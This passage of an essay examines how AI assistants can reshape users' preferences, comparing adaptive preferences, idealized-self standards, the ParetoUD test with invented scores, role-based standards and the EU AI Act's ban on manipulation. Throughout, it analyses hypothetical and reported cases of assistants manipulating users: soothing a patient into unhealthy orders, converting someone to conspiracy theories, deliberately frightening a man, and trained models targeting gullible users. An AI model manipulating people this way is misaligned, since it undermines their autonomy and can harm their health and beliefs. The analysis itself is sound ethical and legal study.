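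Asking users whether they approve of a change after it has happened, as Carroll and colleagues suggest, avoids that problem. But their approval may be part of the change. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster calls a preference adaptive if it has adjusted to what is available through a process the person isn't aware of, as when the fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. He contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have. A user whose feed offers only short videos may honestly report being glad to have lost interest in long ones. Elster's distinction is a reason to ask how the preference formed as well as whether the user endorses it.

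*Constructive Alignment* uses "meta-preferences" differently, to mean five limits that designers place on a system. Bounded influence is one of them. Another, "reflective endorsement", requires that people would not much regret what happened, judging by the preferences they end up with. Converting Bob would meet that requirement. A third, "inner coherence", limits the conflict between a person's short-term wants and their deeper commitments, but the formula measures only how much the two disagree. The assistant could satisfy it either by helping Alice resist burgers or by making her stop caring about her health.

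A fourth limit, "epistemic integrity", prohibits a system from making the factual beliefs that shape people's preferences less accurate. It would rule out telling Alice that burgers are good for her, but not offering sympathy that contains no false statement. Under the fifth, the system should keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want, which favours reminding Alice over trying to settle the matter for her.

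### An ideal self

If both wants and meta-preferences can shift, a designer could choose one set of preferences and hold to it. In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues call this privileged reward. The system scores every step by a single cognitive state θ*, whatever the person currently thinks:

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta^*}(t)\Big]$$

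One way to judge influence is by what a person would approve of in an idealized state, which they may never reach. In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that the right standard is the approval of an ideal observer, who would have to know everything. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested aiming for what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people they wished to be. A more modest version corrects for known weaknesses of will. If someone resolved not to eat doughnuts and then ate one, it would treat this as a lapse, not as evidence of what they value.

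An ideal Alice would understand her illness and wouldn't be hungry. She might tell the assistant to refuse the burger, or she might judge that one burger a month does little damage and that an assistant that overrules her does more. It seems a calm, informed person could reach either conclusion, so the answer depends on how someone imagines the ideal Alice. A company that earns a commission on food deliveries has a reason to imagine one who would allow the burger.

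Data about people's behaviour won't settle which influence is acceptable. Alice may strongly want to be healthy but have a weak will, or she may want it only a little and exaggerate when she talks about it. Her behaviour fits both explanations. Carroll and colleagues cite a proof that, in general, nobody can learn both a person's biases and their goals from behaviour. Even a well-chosen ideal can backfire, as it did for Derek, whose ambition to be a poet led the system to make him unhappy. The method works best for narrow tasks where people already agree on the goal, such as teaching long division.

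A designer could combine several selves instead of choosing one. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people whose values change should decide by a weighted average of their past, present and future values. For Alice, this would give some weight to both her resolution and her craving. Somebody still has to set the weights and assume that the selves' scores share a common scale. Pettigrew was also writing about people making their own decisions, not about an assistant that can influence the average by affecting which future self comes to exist.

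### What every self would accept

Carroll and colleagues propose a test that requires neither an ideal self nor a common scale. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total score that cognitive state θ gives to policy π. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

A policy may influence a person only if none of the person's reachable selves (the set Θ) would prefer the policy of doing nothing (π_noop). From the policies that meet this condition, the ParetoUD objective selects one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other policy among them would suit one self better without suiting another worse.

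Suppose Alice would order the burger herself if she had no assistant. The following invented scores compare four policies:

| Policy | Health-minded Alice | Hungry Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse and argue | +4 | −3 |
| Soothe her worries and order | −6 | +5 |
| Remind her, then order if she insists | +2 | +1 |

The reminder is the only option that both selves score higher than doing nothing, so ParetoUD selects it. This seems right, and it doesn't require deciding which Alice is the real one. Multiplying all of hungry Alice's scores by a thousand wouldn't change the result, because the test compares each self's scores only with that same self's other scores.

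The result is fragile, though. Suppose that months of soothing could turn Alice into someone who finds any mention of her health insulting and scores the reminder at −1. This possible Alice counts as reachable even if the assistant never soothes anyone, so she can veto the reminder, which leaves doing nothing as the only permitted policy. In general, the more ways a system has of changing someone, the more possible selves can object, and the less the system would be allowed to do to help.

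*Constructive Alignment* objects that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues' own results support this, since ParetoUD selects the default policy in four of their five worked examples. They acknowledge that the test is conservative, and suggest that if no action passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. This advice is sensible for a system meant to convert Bob to conspiracy theories, but the test also forbids the AI personal trainer from encouraging Diana to exercise.

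The fifth example shows that agreement among a person's possible selves can permit too much. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant can make him aim for three by making him anxious about dehydration. ParetoUD selects this policy because every self he could become prefers the result to being left alone, even after accounting for the anxiety. Carroll and colleagues mark the outcome as hard to assess. Applying a test of means would at least require asking whether the man knew that the assistant was frightening him on purpose.

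Requiring unanimity can also leave the most important choice unresolved. In another example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and all of Taylor's possible selves agree that remaining undecided would be worst. ParetoUD permits the assistant to talk Taylor into either career and breaks the tie arbitrarily, though most people would want Taylor to make that choice.

### Standards instead of preferences

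All these difficulties may come from asking which preferences to satisfy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target because they fail to capture much of what people value, and because people often construct them from their values when they have to choose. The paper proposes that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

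A dietitian's standards suggest one way to decide which influence is acceptable. A good dietitian tells the truth, explains the risks, respects an adult's decision about lunch and avoids making the patient dependent on them, rather than calculating which of the patient's selves would score a meal highest. An assistant held to the same standards would remind Alice of her request and order the burger if she insisted, and it would never have soothed her to keep her satisfied. These standards allow a lot of influence and don't require predicting who Alice will become.

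The drawback is that nobody has yet settled the role of a general-purpose assistant. Alice might use the same assistant as a dietitian, a friend and a waiter, and a comment on her health that is appropriate from a dietitian would be rude from a waiter. Negotiating the standards also brings back disagreements about which influence is good, now between groups of people instead of between one person's selves. But negotiation lets people argue about those disagreements openly, which is an advantage over hiding them in a reward function.

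### What European law forbids

The European Union has set one such standard by law. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative systems. According to the text reproduced in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025), Article 5(1)(a) applies only if a system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

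Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that take advantage of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic circumstances. This prohibition also applies only when the system materially distorts behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the prohibition, along with manipulative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm. According to Privacy World's summary, *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), persuasion is lawful when it is transparent and respects people's autonomy. The prohibition therefore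 depends on both covertness and harm, two of the factors in definitions of manipulation.

Commentators disagree about whether the EU AI Act's prohibition on manipulation covers a system that learned to manipulate people in training without anyone intending it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the prohibition applies even without an intention to manipulate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reads the word "purposefully" in the Act as requiring proof of a manipulative purpose, which would exclude most such cases.

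The words "or the effect" support the Forum's reading, because they don't require anyone to aim at distorting behaviour. But they don't settle the matter, because a company could use a deceptive technique on purpose without aiming to distort behaviour. It is unclear whether a technique can be purposeful when only the training process selected it. A court that looked for the purpose in the system's own behaviour would need something like a test for intent, and researchers have not yet agreed on one.

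The AI Act's ban on subliminal techniques would probably not help. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) notes that users consciously read what a chatbot writes, so it would be hard to prove that the chatbot influenced them subliminally. Article 5(1)(b) looks more promising for unintended influence, because it doesn't contain the word "purposefully". It could cover a chatbot that learned to exploit elderly users, whatever its developers intended, if the harm was significant. But the models that Williams and colleagues trained targeted gullible users, and gullibility alone is not one of the vulnerabilities the article lists.

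Most of the preference shifts researchers have measured would probably be legal under either provision. The Act regulates distorted behaviour, not changed tastes, and someone who comes to prefer confiding in a chatbot has not necessarily made a harmful decision. Ordering Alice one burger would also be legal. If an assistant had soothed her for a year and she became seriously ill, the harm might be large enough to count under the Act, but a court would still have to decide whether she would have eaten differently without the assistant's soothing.
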